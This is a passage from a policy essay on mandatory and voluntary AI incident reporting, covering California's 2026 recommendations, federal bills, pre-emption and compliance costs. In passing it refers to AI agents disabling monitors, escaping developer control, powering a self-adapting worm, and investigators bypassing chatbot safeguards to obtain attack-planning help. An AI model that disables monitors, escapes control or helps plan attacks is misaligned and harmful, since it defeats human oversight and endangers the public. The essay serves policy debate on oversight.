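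The aviation system works alongside compulsory accident reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) argues for a similar mixture in AI, based on a study of incident reporting in other sectors. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine such systems in safety-critical industries, also counts near misses as incidents and discusses whether a regulator or an agency without enforcement powers should run the system. An AI law could require the four events in the sample trigger to be reported to a regulator, while an engineer who suspects that a monitoring tool misses things could report this in confidence to a body that cannot punish anyone.

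### What went wrong with cyber incident reports

Cybersecurity is a less encouraging precedent. In January 2023, the FBI announced that it had spent seven months inside the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' computers and demanded a ransom. Only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Most had no general duty to report, so the figure is not evidence that a mandatory regime would fail. But the FBI could calculate this figure only because it had Hive's records. An AI regulator would need a source independent of developers, such as audits or reports from victims, to know how much they were leaving out.

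In 2022 Congress passed a law that calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left the details to a federal agency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, complained that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. It expected the phrase "critical safety incident" to cause similar problems. A legislature can avoid some of this delay by listing specific events in the statute, as the sample trigger does, and letting a regulator add to the list.

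In its 2024 draft of the rules, the responsible agency estimated that they would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce around 210,000 reports by 2033. The total cost to industry and government would be $2.6 billion, or about $12,000 per report. At that price, reporting the 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to California's investigators would have cost the company and the state about $1 million together. AI incidents are probably harder to investigate, but even ten times that cost would be small for one of the largest developers. Cost is therefore a weak objection to having the largest developers report near misses, though a stronger one for small companies.

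A state office is unlikely to be overloaded with tens of thousands of urgent reports, because frontier AI has a few dozen developers at most. Its problem would be a lack of expertise. A ten-page report on how an agent disabled a monitor is of little use if nobody in the office can judge whether the proposed repair will work. IAPS accordingly includes government resourcing among its conditions for useful reports.

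Duplication is harder to avoid. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, from 22 agencies. From January 2027, a frontier developer could owe reports on the same event to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines. Filling in four forms would take engineers away from repairs in the first days of an emergency. The governments could accept one common form and still keep their own powers. Delaney and colleagues have drafted a similar common structure for internal-use reports, meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU.

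A developer's reports would not cover a model it no longer controls. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If criminals released such a worm, the company that published the model might learn of it from the news. Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. Victims, security firms and researchers would have to supply most of the reports, so a law that accepts reports only from frontier developers would miss this route to disaster.

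### What OpenAI and California have proposed

In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for attacks on other organisations. This would help with detection, but the proposed wording is narrow. It would not cover the visa applications, which compromised no confidential information. It might also leave out a model that took over its own developer's systems, even though that may be the last warning before an attack on someone else.

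California's recommendations of November 2026 are much broader. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the news site CalMatters, they call for a 48-hour deadline, wider incident reporting, and extending legal protection to contractors and former employees who report dangers. An employee of an outside testing company who saw an escape could then warn the state without relying on older employment law.

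The state would also set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, which SB 53 lacks. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests, have access to the models, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then compare these findings with the developer's incident reports. The state might assign the evaluators, so that a developer could no longer choose a lenient one.

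It remains unclear which developers are covered. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) advertises standards for "all AI developers", which could include a two-person company with a chatbot, whereas UA.News describes duties on major developers of advanced models.

If officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, the shutdown power would let them order a developer to halt a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

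Being able to order a shutdown would fill the largest gap in the powers of California's reporting office, which cannot stop anything today. But officials would still need timely information. If they learned of an escape only at the 48-hour deadline, they might order a shutdown after the agent had already done the damage. An order to a developer would also not affect stolen copies of the weights. The recommendation that developers show in advance that they can shut down their models may therefore be as valuable as the power to order a shutdown.

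The last major proposal would allow the state to cap recursive self-improvement (models that build their own successors) and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The disclosure is easier to justify than the cap. If the share of a company's computing power used this way rose from 5% to 40% in six months, officials would have good reason to ask how its staff were checking the results. To set a cap, the state would have to choose a number, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement. The state would also have to judge how likely a disaster is, which a duty to report mostly avoids.

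None of this is binding without legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January.

### Washington and the states

No federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, as Fischer and Presta noted at the end of November. After the visa applications became public, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this, according to Hoefer, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House will probably cooperate. But without a statute there is no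 defined trigger for reporting and no clear penalty for failing to report, and a later administration could drop the process.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with bipartisan support, covers transparency, independent evaluation, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents, according to RadarFirst, a compliance software company. It had not become law as of December 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has called for quick legislation on AI safety threats and plans one of the committee's first hearings on AI.

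She was responding to an investigation she had requested from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and in less than 12 hours of testing obtained usable information for an attack from each. A government can therefore discover some dangers without a report from any developer, but only in models it can access. The investigators could not have tested a model that existed only inside a company.

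A federal law might also reduce what states learn. Congress can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor. If a federal law required reports only of actual injuries, California could still demand reports of near misses if that law were a floor, which states may exceed, but not if it were a ceiling. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before Congress, would exempt events in structured testing. If that bill set a ceiling, the exemption would block even the rule on evaluations that OpenAI requested.

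There is a reasonable case for a single federal regime, since it would spare companies from duplicate reports and one well-defended federal office is probably a safer place for sensitive files than many state offices. But Congress could get most of these benefits without barring states from requiring more. SB 53 already lets California accept reports made under a federal standard at least substantially equivalent to its own, and New York would receive a copy. So pre-emption matters most when the federal standard is weaker than the state ones.

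### Do the largest companies gain?

The charge that OpenAI asked for stricter rules to protect its lead has some merit, because compliance costs don't grow in proportion to a company's size. Suppose monitoring, record-keeping and a small reporting team cost $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.015% for one with $20 billion. A large company can also help write the standards and may propose tests that its own models already pass.

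The charge applies much more to some proposals than others. Compulsory testing at every stage of development could delay a newcomer by months, and a surcharge that California is considering on auditors' fees would add to the price. A duty to report specific events costs little if none of them happens. That duty may even hurt the largest companies more, since they run the most agents and will have the most to report.

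| Proposal | Main addition | Burden on a small developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | Monitoring of training and evaluation for attacks on third parties | Moderate, because monitoring has fixed costs | No law yet |
| GovAI's brief | Reports of near misses, preserved data and independent investigations | Low to moderate, depending on the data rules | Recommendations |
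| California's recommendations | Reports within 48 hours, baseline standards, licensed testers, emergency shutdown and a possible cap on self-improvement | High if the standards cover all developers | Recommendations that need legislation |
| White House process | A federal channel for breaches, hacks and other incidents | Low | In design since October; no statute behind it |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal rules on evaluation, risk management and serious incidents | Depends on which developers it covers | Bill before the House |

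Requiring every frontier developer to report the most dangerous events is better than exempting small companies altogether, because a small company's model can also escape or help someone build a weapon. The form should be short enough to complete in an hour, and expensive duties, such as yearly audits and full internal-use reports, should apply only to companies that can easily pay for them. California's law already divides its duties roughly this way, but it would also need a penalty for smaller developers that fail to report.
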